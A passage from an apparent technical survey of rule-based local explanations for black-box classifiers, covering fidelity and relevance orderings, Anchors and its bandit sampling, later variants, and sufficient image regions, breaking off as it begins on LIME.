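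Four measurements are useful at each width: fidelity on the neighbours used in the search, fidelity on held-out neighbours, the share of inputs whose rule changed from the previous width, and the computing time. If both fidelities rise, the narrower beam was missing good rules. If only fidelity on the search neighbours rises, the wider beam is finding rules that fit those neighbours by chance. If neither rises but the rules keep changing, many rules fit the data equally well.

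A wider beam can occasionally return a worse rule than a narrow one, because extensions of the additional rules can push out the rule that would have led to the best result. This is another reason to look at averages over many inputs. A sensible choice is the smallest width after which fidelity on held-back inputs stops improving by more than its standard error. The user should then measure fidelity again on inputs that played no part in the choice, since the best of six widths may have scored well partly by luck.

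## Choosing among rules that fit equally well

A search often ends with many rules that have the same fidelity, and the program or its user still has to choose which one to show. The choice matters because two perfect rules can lead a chemist to different conclusions. Suppose both of these match the network on all her neighbours:

- if the molecule contains a hydrogen atom with a charge of at least 0.115, it is carcinogenic;
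- if the molecule has a positive result in the mouse lymphoma test, it is carcinogenic.

The hydrogen rule might lead her to conclude that the network bases its predictions on molecular structure and could screen compounds that nobody has made yet. If she saw the mouse rule instead, she might conclude that the network relies mostly on a laboratory result and is of little use for untested compounds. She can't use the neighbours to choose between these conclusions.

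The same problem arises in *abduction*, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) notes that abduction generally produces multiple explanations, which are typically not equally compelling. Logicians usually prefer simple explanations, either those with the fewest parts or those from which no part can be removed. But *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) points out that neither criterion can single out one explanation. It suggests a priority ordering for cases such as medicine, where treating one symptom may matter more than treating the others. Srinivasan and colleagues also use an ordering they got from an expert.

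### Fidelity first, relevance second

Srinivasan and colleagues label each rule with its fidelity and its relevance. Relevance comes from a *relevance ordering*, an expert's ranking of the concepts that appear in the features. They compare fidelity first and use relevance only to choose between rules with equal fidelity. A rule with a fidelity of 0.95 therefore beats one with 0.94, however irrelevant its conditions are.

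A full Bayesian score would instead add the logarithm of a rule's likelihood (how probable the network's predictions are if the rule holds) to the logarithm of its prior probability. This requires a number for every rule's prior, but an expert who ranks genetic tests above atoms hasn't said whether rules about tests are twice or a hundred times as plausible. A large enough difference in priors could also give a worse-fitting rule the higher score.

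Srinivasan and colleagues also considered a comparison without prior probabilities, in which one rule beats another only if it is at least as good on both fidelity and relevance. This method can't rank a faithful rule about atoms against a slightly less faithful but more relevant one about tests, and they write that it usually leaves many rules incomparable. Preferring the shortest rule doesn't help the chemist either, because the hydrogen rule and the mouse rule both have one condition.

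A weakness of the dictionary order is that even the smallest difference in fidelity takes absolute priority. With 12 neighbours, a rule about atoms that gets one more neighbour right, perhaps by luck, beats a rule about genetic tests. It might be better to treat all rules within one error of the best as tied and choose among them by relevance.

### When the most faithful rule is also the most likely

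Srinivasan and colleagues show that, under some conditions, maximising fidelity also maximises likelihood, so that relevance then chooses among the most likely rules. They use a formula that allows for some noise:

log-likelihood = P × log((1 − ε)/θ + ε) + N × log((1 − ε)/(1 − θ) + ε) + E × log ε

*P* is the number of neighbours with the explained prediction that satisfy the rule, *N* is the number with a different prediction that fail it, and *E* is the number of errors. θ is the share of all possible examples that the rule covers, and ε is the noise level. If two rules have the same θ, and one has *P* and *N* at least as high as the other's, then its fidelity and likelihood are also at least as high.

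Fidelity and likelihood can rank rules differently when these conditions don't hold. In the example with 12 neighbours, rule A has *P* = 5 and *N* = 5, while rule B has *P* = 6 and *N* = 3, so A has the higher fidelity. Suppose each rule covers 1% of all examples and ε is 0.1. Each neighbour counted in *P* multiplies the likelihood by about 90, each one counted in *N* by 1.01, and each error by 0.1, so B's likelihood is about nine times A's.

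Likelihood can also separate rules that tie on fidelity. Suppose all three of the chemist's neighbours have the explained prediction and there is no noise. Each neighbour then multiplies a rule's likelihood by 1/θ, so a rule that covers 1% of all examples has 1,000 times the likelihood of one that covers 10%. Three neighbours would be unlikely to fall within such a narrow rule by accident. A full Bayesian score would therefore favour the narrower rule unless the prior counteracted this, whereas the dictionary order ranks the two rules by relevance alone.

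### Relevance as an interval

The expert was R. D. King, who ranked the concepts for all seven datasets. For carcinogenicity, he gave them four levels:

1. atoms and bonds;
2. functional groups and rings;
3. known warning signs of carcinogenicity;
4. results of genetic tests.

A feature can combine concepts from several levels, so its relevance is an interval from the lowest level to the highest. These are the intervals for the five conditions in the chemist's rule:

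| Condition | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom with a minimum charge | [1, 1] |
| Carbon atom with a minimum charge | [1, 1] |
| Six-membered ring and positive Ames test | [2, 4] |
| Negative Salmonella test and positive mouse test | [4, 4] |
| Positive mouse test and two chromosome tests | [4, 4] |

The interval for a whole rule runs from the lowest level in any of its conditions to the highest, so here it is [1, 4]. One interval ranks at least as high as another if its lower and upper ends are each at least as high as the other's. So [2, 4] ranks above [1, 4], but [2, 3] and [1, 4] are incomparable, because [2, 3] starts higher and [1, 4] ends higher.

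Using intervals penalises rules that mix important concepts with unimportant ones. King had told Srinivasan and colleagues that rules often "seem to mix apples and oranges together", but added that a program may do this because it lacks the concepts to express something better.

Some evidence suggests that his rankings are useful for prediction. Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, gave a rule-learning program its background concepts in stages, starting with the most relevant. The program found models about as accurate as those it learned from all the concepts at once, and it took much less time. It also did better than when they added concepts in random order. This supports the ranking as a guide to chemistry, but a network may still rely on concepts that a chemist would rank low.

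A single relevance level per concept is also rather crude. According to *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, a positive Salmonella test is highly predictive of cancer in rodents for some classes of chemicals, such as aromatic amines, but less so for others, such as chlorinated organic compounds. Srinivasan and colleagues let an expert define important combinations as new concepts. In the trains problem, for example, "has a short closed car" could have a higher level than either "short" or "closed". They planned to make the relevance information more detailed.

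### Regrouping the chemist's rule

The chemist's five-condition rule has a fidelity of 1. Srinivasan and colleagues then try to raise its relevance without changing its fidelity, by making it a *structured explanation*. This groups the conditions under new intermediate concepts. For example:

- the molecule is carcinogenic if it has properties X and Y;
- it has X if it meets both conditions with an interval of [4, 4];
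- it has Y if it meets the other three conditions.

Replacing X and Y with their definitions gives back the original five conditions, so the structured rule covers the same molecules and has the same fidelity. Its relevance is a set of two intervals, [4, 4] for X and [1, 4] for Y. A set A ranks at least as high as a set B if, for every interval in B, A contains an interval that is at least as high. The structured rule therefore ranks above the original, whose only interval is [1, 4].

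The regrouping shown here is one of three that Srinivasan and colleagues list. The other two make X from just one of the [4, 4] conditions and put everything else in Y. All three have the same intervals, so the ordering meant to break ties leaves them tied. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the benefit as separating the test results from conditions that mix high and low relevance, but only the regrouping shown here fully does this.

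Their way of comparing sets is also strange in that a low interval does not lower a set's rank if the set contains a higher one. The structured rule therefore ranks exactly as high as a rule with only the two [4, 4] conditions. Regrouping gives the rule full credit for the test results, even though the conditions about hydrogen and carbon remain in it. A chemist might find it more natural to separate the two atom conditions from the three that involve tests, but that grouping gives [1, 1] and [2, 4] and ranks lower than the published regroupings.

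A rule with only the two [4, 4] conditions would also beat the original five-condition rule. Either this two-condition rule had lower fidelity or the beam search missed it, but the article doesn't show which.

### How often relevance changed the choice

Using neighbours within distance 5, Srinivasan and colleagues measured how often adding relevance led to a better-ranked explanation than fidelity alone. They also counted how often the chosen explanation was structured, at distances 5 and 10.

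| Dataset | Relevance levels | Relevance changed the choice | Structured, distance 5 | Structured, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Carcinogenesis | 4 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| DssTox | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amine | 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choline | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scop | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxic | 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The article's discussion gives mutagenesis four levels, but its appendix lists five.)

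Relevance could not have changed anything on DssTox, because every concept there has the same level. Srinivasan and colleagues conjecture that relevance matters more when the ranking has more levels. The results fit this, but neighbourhood size could also explain them. Mutagenesis and carcinogenesis had the smallest neighbourhoods, with about five and three molecules, so they probably had the most ties to break. Testing the conjecture would require merging some levels on one dataset while keeping the neighbours the same.

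Breaking ties by relevance often changed which rule was chosen, but the figures don't show that a chemist would find the new choices better. Any other way of breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, would also change many choices.

Structured explanations were rare because most of the rules were short. Splitting a rule into two groups, with at least two conditions in one of them, takes at least three conditions. At distance 5, the average rule had fewer than three on every dataset except DssTox. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest that structuring mainly benefits longer rules. The chemist's rule has five conditions, so it is not a typical example.

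### Whether the ranking can hide a network's odd reasons

An expert's ranking favours explanations the expert would expect, and this could hide a network's mistakes. Suppose an expert had ranked parts of the animal above the background in the wolf and husky experiment, and snow and pale fur occurred together in every nearby photograph. A rule about snow and a rule about fur would fit equally well, and the ranking would pick fur even though the classifier relied on snow. The user would then see a sensible reason to trust a bad classifier.

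The dictionary order gives some protection. If a nearby photograph shows a pale animal on grass and the classifier doesn't label it "wolf", the snow rule has higher fidelity and is chosen, whatever the ranking. This protection depends on having many varied neighbours. On the carcinogenesis data, with three neighbours on average, relevance changed the choice in 77% of cases, so the expert's expectations strongly influenced what the user saw.

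Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students whether they trusted a model for bail decisions that used information the students considered unacceptable. Few who saw the model itself trusted it, but most who saw an explanation that left out the unacceptable information did, although all the explanations had nearly the same fidelity. The explanations were deliberately misleading, but a ranking not designed to mislead could have a similar effect if it consistently places acceptable features above unacceptable ones that fit equally well.

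A simple precaution is to show both the most and the least relevant of the tied rules. A chemist looking for a hypothesis would be more interested in the most relevant rule, while a developer looking for faults should probably start with the least relevant.

The choice can also come from a model instead of an expert. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* uses its readable network, in which each unit stands for a logical feature built from simpler ones. The explanation comes from the output unit with the strongest activation and shows how its feature was built. On artificial trains, these explanations always contained the correct condition, a short closed car, compared with 40% of the time for a random choice among the active output units.

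On the chess problem, the same method produced 19 kinds of faulty explanation. Many required two pieces to be in the same row or column, when the correct rule also allowed neighbouring rows or columns. Such a rule fits the position being explained as well as the correct rule does, but it is too narrow. An expert's ranking of concepts might not have prevented this error, since both rules concern where the pieces stand.

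### Showing every minimal rule

A program could avoid choosing by showing all the *minimal* rules, those that lose fidelity if any condition is removed. The chemist would then see both the hydrogen rule and the mouse rule, and would know that both fit the neighbours equally well. Lakkaraju and Bastani found some support for showing more than one explanation. When they let six participants explore several explanations of the bail model, only one trusted the model, though six people are too few to establish much.

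Choosing is difficult because there can be so many rules. *On the Complexity of Finding Second-Best Abductive Explanations* (2012) notes that a problem can easily have exponentially many explanations. For example, suppose a perfect rule has to exclude five neighbours, and each lacks five active features that all the other neighbours have. Each minimal rule then contains one feature from each group of five, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 minimal rules.

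A program could show the chemist 25 features instead of 3,125 rules by listing the five groups, with a note that any one feature from each group will do. Real groups would overlap, so the list would be less tidy, but it would still show which conditions are interchangeable. The relevance ordering could then be used to sort the features within each group without hiding any.

More data can also break a tie. Any nearby molecule that satisfies only one of the hydrogen and mouse rules would separate them, even if nobody knows whether the molecule causes cancer. Srinivasan and colleagues used only training molecules, which leaves more ties.

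### Tests with users

Srinivasan and colleagues did not study whether relevance or regrouping makes rules easier to understand. They acknowledge that even the expert who ranked the features may not understand the result, and they propose asking an expert to rate structured and unstructured explanations. People may also misread short rules. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, discuss twenty biases that could affect how people interpret logical rules. They draw on general psychology and call for experiments on machine learning itself.

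Later experiments suggest that logical explanations can help or harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, using rules that a program had learned. People given short, easy-to-apply rules played better than those who learned alone. People given complex rules played worse than those who had no explanation.

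The helpful rules used an intermediate concept called a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. One rule was to look for a move that creates two pairs while the opponent has none. Counting pairs saves the player from working through the next few moves. The intermediate concepts in a structured DRM explanation don't save similar work, because the chemist still has to check all five conditions. Someone also has to name these concepts.

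*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of simplifying explanations on 99 people. Participants saw two examples of a category, such as slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation, and then classified new examples. Some explanations merged interchangeable details, such as replacing "water" with "water or mud". Others left out details that never affected the answer. Merging made participants more accurate, and people whose explanations had both changes answered faster than those who saw full explanations. Neither change significantly affected their confidence.

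The evidence for accuracy is fairly weak, since the overall difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.049). Merging also differs from regrouping, because it makes a condition more general instead of collecting several under one concept. Merging is closer to showing the chemist which conditions are interchangeable.

The test in *Beyond Attribution* (2024) was closer to the chemist's situation, because participants had to reason about a model's behaviour. It compared rules made of image concepts with explanations that gave each concept a score. The 18 participants, all graduate students, did better with the rules, by 8.1% in precision and 3.0% in coverage. A similar experiment could test the relevance ordering by giving some chemists the most relevant of the tied rules and others a random one, then asking both groups to predict the network's answers for new molecules.

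## Anchors and other searches for sufficient conditions

A chemist who has a rule may want to use it to avoid running the network on every new molecule. If a molecule meets the rule's conditions, she predicts the network's answer from the rule, and otherwise she runs the network. For this use, the rule only has to be a *sufficient condition*, a conjunction that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Many other molecules may get the same answer without meeting the rule's conditions.

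A search for such rules scores them by precision instead of fidelity. In the example with 12 neighbours, "A and C" is a valid sufficient condition, although it misses p6.

Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which they call an anchor. They don't maximise precision alone because a rule that lists every feature of the input has perfect precision but covers almost nothing else. With a threshold of 0.95, three rules in the example qualify: "A and C", "B and C", and "A, B and C". The best is "B and C", because it covers six neighbours and the others each cover five.

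### The objective

Let *x* be the input, *f* the model, and *D* a random process that produces altered versions of *x*. For a rule *A* that holds for *x*,

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for a *z* drawn from *D* that satisfies *A*

coverage(A) = probability that a *z* drawn from *D* satisfies *A*.

A program can only estimate the precision from samples, so the precision must be at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

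Real neighbours could hardly ever meet this standard. Even if every sampled input has the explained prediction, it takes 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The neighbourhoods in the DRM experiments averaged between 3 and 83 molecules, and only some of these would satisfy any given rule. Anchors gets its samples by keeping the features in the rule and changing the rest:

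- in a table, the other values come from a randomly chosen row of real data;
- in a text, random words of the same part of speech replace the other words, and similar words are more likely;
- in an image, another picture covers the other super-pixels.

For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a network rated as positive, the anchor was "not" and "bad" together. Other anchors revealed odd behaviour. A system for answering questions about pictures replied "dog" when asked which animal a photograph showed, and the anchor was the word "What" alone. It also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

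A short anchor can be trivial, however. If the model gives the same prediction to 95% of all altered inputs, almost any condition will pass the test. As with fidelity, a user needs to know how well a constant guess would do.

### Deciding which rules deserve more samples

The search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Every sample requires running the model, so the program should use few samples on candidates that are clearly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is a slot machine. Pulling its arm means generating one input that satisfies the rule, and a win means the model makes the same prediction for that input as for the original.

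They use a procedure called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. To find the single best candidate, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each candidate's precision from the samples so far, and calculate a range of plausible values.
2. Take the candidate with the highest estimate as the leader. Among the others, take the one whose range reaches highest as its rival.
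3. If the top of the rival's range is at most ε above the bottom of the leader's, choose the leader and stop.
4. Otherwise, draw one more sample for each of the two and return to step 1.

"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities *p* and *q* are:

d(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

After *n* samples with an observed precision of *p*, the range contains every *q* for which n × d(p, q) is at most some number β. A higher β gives more confidence and wider ranges. Suppose β is 5 and the program has drawn 100 samples for each of three candidates:

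| Candidate | Observed precision | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| R2 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| R3 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.74 |

R1 leads and R2 is its rival. The top of R2's range is 0.12 above the bottom of R1's, which is more than the ε of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues use, so the program draws more samples for R1 and R2 but none for R3. If the observed precisions stay the same, about 25 more samples of each are enough to bring the gap below ε. The KL ranges help because they never exceed 1, the highest possible precision, whereas a common simpler formula would give R1 a range from 0.79 to 1.11.

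Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence in favour of this kind of "smart sampling" over "racing", which samples all the remaining candidates equally and drops the worst ones as it goes.

R1 won the comparison but doesn't yet qualify as an anchor, because the range for its precision still includes values well below the 0.95 threshold. The program keeps sampling until the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. With β at 5, this takes about 410 samples for a rule with an observed precision of 0.98, but about 4,400 for one with 0.96. Separating two nearly equal candidates can also take very many samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a higher tolerance or a cap on samples in such cases.

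The full search keeps the ten best candidates at each step, using a version of KL-LUCB that selects several candidates at once. Once it has found an anchor, it drops every rule whose coverage isn't greater than the anchor's. This pruning is safe because adding conditions never increases coverage. The search always finds an anchor, because fixing every feature leaves only the input itself.

KL-LUCB guarantees that each choice is probably close to the best available at that step, but the final rule may still be far from the best. A search guided by precision can go wrong in the same way as one guided by fidelity, and in the 12-neighbour example a search of width 1 again misses "B and C".

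### Precision and coverage in the 2018 tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tables of data, about people's incomes, reoffending after prison, and loans. For each table they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), a set of 400 decision trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They found anchors for one part of the data and measured precision and coverage on another:

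| Data | Precision, regression | Precision, trees | Precision, network | Coverage, regression | Coverage, trees | Coverage, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Reoffending | 95.8% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 99.7% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

Precision was above 95% in seven of the nine cases and close to 95% in the other two. Coverage was much lower, and the neural network's anchors had the lowest coverage on all three tables. On the reoffending data, the network's average anchor applied to about one person in 90.

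To cover more cases, Ribeiro and colleagues picked a set of anchors one at a time, choosing each to add as many new cases as possible. For the trees on the reoffending data, ten anchors together covered about half of the cases.

Inputs near the model's decision boundary get long anchors. One model predicted with probability 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, sex, age group and occupation. A user could learn little from this except that almost any change would alter the prediction.

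### What the text version of Anchors really does

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the official Anchors program for texts and found that its default settings differ from the 2018 description in two ways. The program replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2, instead of using similar words. It also looks for the shortest rule that reaches the threshold, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

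Because of the placeholder, a rule can meet the precision threshold while omitting a word the model requires, if the review repeats that word often enough. Suppose a model rates a review as positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words, as it should. If the review instead contains "very" several times, the rule that requires only "good" fails on a sample only when the program replaces every "very". With four, this happens one time in 16, so the rule's precision is 15/16, or 0.94, which is below the threshold. With five, the precision is 31/32, or 0.97, which meets it.

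"Very" therefore disappears from the explanation when it appears in the review five times instead of four, although the prediction depends on the word as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times on each version of the review, and the word disappeared in most runs on the version with five. LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

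Lopardo and colleagues give a more reassuring result for a simplified version of Anchors that tries every rule. They prove that, under mild assumptions, when the model adds up word weights, this version uses only words that favour the prediction. It starts with the words that have the highest weight multiplied by a measure of rarity.

They found a similar pattern for neural networks, with the network's sensitivity to each word in place of the weight. The overlap between the predicted and actual anchors (the number of words in both divided by the number in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.76, and was higher when the network was unsure. When the network is very confident, many short rules reach the threshold, and the program picks among them more or less at random. The official program can even include a word that has no effect on the model's output, which the simplified version never does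 when it uses the exact precision.

### Reusing earlier rules

The sampling makes Anchors slow when the model is large. *MAnchors* reduces the work by storing rules from earlier searches. When a rule reaches a precision of 0.8, the program saves it together with the input. For a new input, it looks for a similar one in its memory and adapts the saved rule in two steps:

1. It replaces each feature in the saved rule with the most similar feature of the new input. A rule that requires "best" in a film review might become one that requires "nice" in a sentence about a helpful man.
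2. It continues the usual search from this rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

Saving unfinished rules makes sense because they are general enough to suit many inputs. These are the average times per explanation:

| Task and model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama 3 (8B) | 513 s | 59 s | 8.74 times | 87% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32 s | 19 s | 1.69 times | 32% |
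| Images, YOLOv8 | 61 s | 32 s | 1.92 times | 47% |
| Income, random forest | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.11 times | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87 times | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76 times | 46% |

The gain was by far the largest for Llama, a language model that takes a lot of compute to run. But the rules became slightly worse. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. For Gemma-2-2B, another language model, coverage on one dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13. A saved rule can include conditions that don't suit the new input, and the search then has to add others.

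The experiments used a δ of 0.6. Under the paper's definition of an anchor, this requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches the threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 experiments. A smaller δ would need more samples, which might change the speed-up.

### Filling in features from a model of the data

Wang and colleagues fill in the features outside a rule using a *probabilistic circuit*, a trained model of the data that can quickly calculate the probability of any partial set of features. Precision is then the chance that the classifier makes the same decision when the other features vary as they do in real data.

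Calculating this precision exactly is NP-hard, even when the classifier and the model of the data are both very simple. The search therefore maximises the *expected prediction*, the classifier's average output over all the ways of filling in the other features. The average also reflects the classifier's confidence, whereas precision treats an output of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

Precision and average output can rank rules differently. Suppose the classifier predicts "yes" when its output is at least 0.5. Under one rule it always outputs 0.51, and under another it outputs 0.99 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. The first rule has a precision of 1 and an average output of 0.51, and the second has a precision of 0.8 and an average output of 0.79. The search ranks the second rule higher, although only the first guarantees the prediction.

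Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how low the precision can be. If *E* is the expected prediction, *T* the threshold for "yes", and *U* the highest output possible under the rule, then

precision > (E − T)/(U − T).

With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an average output of 0.9 guarantees a precision above 0.8.

If two rules have the same expected prediction, the beam search ranks the one with greater coverage higher, meaning the one whose features are more common in the data.

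Wang and colleagues compared their rules with anchors on handwritten 3s and 5s. They set the Anchors threshold to 0.95, but under their model of the data the anchors had an average precision of only 0.66, not much better than guessing between two digits. Their own rules reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. Part of this advantage comes from testing with the same model of the data that guided their search. Even so, anyone who relied on the 0.95 for realistic digits would probably have been misled.

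Anchors did well on income data with 11 features. They used two features on average and had a precision of 0.98, about the same as the rules from Wang and colleagues. They had trouble with digits, possibly because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so changing them independently produces pictures unlike any real digit.

The digit rules also included black pixels where the other digit would have a stroke. A pixel is either black or white, so a rule can require that a stroke is absent.

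### Sufficient parts of a picture

Some methods for images hide everything outside a chosen set of regions and run the network once on the result, instead of sampling. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a picture into 49 square patches and hides patches by blurring them or setting them to zero. A set of patches is sufficient if the network gives the class at least 90% of the probability it gave for the whole picture. It is a *minimal sufficient explanation* if no smaller set within it is sufficient.

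Their beam search adds one patch at a time and considers only the 15 patches that a heatmap of important regions rates highest. They applied it to the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of the pictures. Ten patches chosen directly by either of two heatmap methods were enough for only about 50%.

Many pictures have several sufficient sets. For a photograph of a goldfinch, each of three regions was enough on its own. The paper gives conflicting numbers for how common this is. With a beam width of 15, one table gives two as the most common number of non-overlapping explanations per picture, but another shows that 79% of pictures have only one.

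Shitole and colleagues display the sets in a *structured attention graph*. Several minimal sufficient sets are at the top, and each link downwards removes one patch and shows how far the network's confidence drops. In a study, 100 participants judged which of two partly hidden versions of a picture would get the higher score. Those who saw the graphs were right significantly more often than those who saw heatmaps.

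Vasu and colleagues apply the same idea to labelled objects and raise the threshold to 95% of the original score. Their search works as follows:

1. Start with a completely blurred picture.
2. For each set of visible objects in the beam, reveal one more object and run the network.
3. If the score reaches 95% of the original, put the set aside as sufficient and don't extend it.
4. Keep the highest-scoring sets among the rest, and go back to step 2 until none are left.
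5. Delete any sufficient set that contains a smaller one.

They prove that every set the search returns is sufficient, which follows from step 3. They also state that no returned set contains unnecessary objects, but step 5, as they describe it, compares a set only with others the search has found. A narrow beam could therefore return "bed, wall and lamp" without having tried "wall and lamp".

The other part of their theorem, that a wide enough beam finds every minimal sufficient set, doesn't need the assumption that revealing another object never lowers the score. By definition, a minimal sufficient set contains no smaller sufficient set, so the search never stops early on the way to it, and a wide enough beam keeps every partial set along the way.

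The assumption matters more for interpreting the result. If revealing a sofa can lower the score, "bed" may be sufficient when only the bed is visible but not when the sofa is visible too. The presence of a bed would then not be a sufficient condition for "bedroom" in the usual sense.

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on scenes (ADE20K) and on objects made of parts (Pascal-Parts), using VGG-19, an older kind of image network, and ViT-B, a transformer. The table gives each score as a share of the full picture's score. The last column shows how often a single ordered list of rules, built from the explanations of many pictures, matched the network's answer.

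| Pictures | Network | Score without the chosen objects | Score with only one sufficient set | Agreement of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 0.113 | 0.992 | 74% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 0.314 | 1.029 | 76% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 0.219 | 0.961 | 50% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 0.339 | 0.955 | 53% |

The scores with only one set are high largely because the search accepts a set only if it keeps 95% of the score. The scores without the chosen objects are more informative. They show that the network depended heavily on those objects, although the transformer kept about a third of its score and must have used other evidence. But removing every object that appears in any of the explanations may blur most of the picture, which could lower the score whatever the objects were. Removing other objects of the same total size would be a useful comparison.

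The rule lists are much less faithful than the individual explanations. The best list scores 76%, but Vasu and colleagues argue that it explains about 85% of the network's behaviour, because the network is right about 90% of the time. However, they describe the 76% as agreement with the network's decisions. If so, the list reproduces 76% of the network's behaviour, not 85%.

The lists probably do badly because a set that is sufficient in one picture may not be in another. A bed was enough in 26% of the bedroom pictures, but in another 25% both the bed and the wall were needed. In 4% the wall alone was enough, though walls are not a reliable sign of a bedroom. The search tests one particular wall, with its own colour, lighting and shape, but the rule contains only the word "wall".

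### How the filling-in decides what is sufficient

The single neuron with inputs A, B and C shows how much depends on what replaces the other features. The rule "if A, then 1" fails only when B is false and C is true, so its precision depends on how often that combination comes up:

| How B and C vary | Precision of "if A, then 1" |
|---|---|
| Both are always false | 1 |
| Each is true half the time, independently | 0.75 |
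| B is true half the time and C a tenth of the time, independently | 0.95 |
| B is true half the time, and C is true exactly when B is false | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the rule is sufficient in the first and third rows but not in the second and fourth, although the neuron is the same in all four. Hiding the rest of a picture resembles the first row, because it tests only one alternative. Replacing words with a placeholder resembles the second. The last two rows could both describe real data, and only a sampler that respects the relations between features would distinguish them.

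The methods also differ in what they count as securing the prediction:

| Method | What replaces the other features | When a rule is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors, tables | Values from a real row | At least 95% of samples keep the prediction |
| Anchors, text (2018 description) | Similar words | The same |
| Anchors, text (default program) | A placeholder, half the time | The same |
| Wang and colleagues | Values from a model of the data | No other rule of the allowed length has a higher average output |
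| Shitole and colleagues | Blur or zeros | One altered picture keeps 90% of the class's probability |
| Vasu and colleagues | Blur | One altered picture keeps 95% of the class's score |

The last two tests don't even ensure that the network gives the same answer. Suppose blurring the picture changes the probability of "bedroom" from 0.40 to 0.37 and that of "living room" from 0.35 to 0.45. "Bedroom" keeps more than 90% of its probability, but the network's answer changes to "living room".

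Realistic filling-in is best for the chemist who wants to predict the network's output for real molecules, but it is less suitable for finding out which features the network relies on. Like real neighbours, realistic samples can't separate features that nearly always occur together, so "pale fur" may pass as sufficient for "wolf" even if the network responds only to snow. Unrealistic samples can separate such features. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced everything around parts of a beagle with unrelated pictures, and the network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when the dog had no legs or appeared to be underwater.

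An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can have exceptions even if the sampler is perfect. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 doesn't let a user rule out any set of predictions on any finite sample of other inputs. Such a tree can treat tiny regions separately, so for any predictions proposed for those inputs, some tree makes exactly those predictions and still gives the anchor its stated precision. Seeing several anchors doesn't help if they don't overlap.

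This is a strict standard, because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. If she draws an input at random from the sampler and it satisfies the anchor, she can still expect the stated prediction 95% of the time. But a chemist usually has a particular molecule in mind, and she can't be certain it isn't one of the exceptions.

Günther and colleagues show that anchors do become informative if the user knows that the tree has limited depth, or if the precision is exactly 1. Random sampling can't establish a precision of exactly 1, because exceptions may be too rare to appear in the sample.

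## How the rules compare with linear, Shapley and tree-based explanations

A conjunction is one way to describe a network near one input. LIME and SHAP, the best-known alternatives, give each feature a number. LORE extracts a rule from a small decision tree, and LIME-Aleph learns rules about how the parts of a picture are arranged.

### Fitting a weighted sum

LIME explains a prediction in four steps:

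1. Make altered copies of the input by keeping a random selection of its active features and switching off the rest.
2. Get the network's output for each copy, such as the probability of "carcinogenic".
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input.
4. Choose at most *K* features and fit a weighted sum of them to the network's outputs.

If *f*(z) is the network's output for a copy *z* and *g*(z) is the weighted sum, LIME looks for the *g* with the smallest

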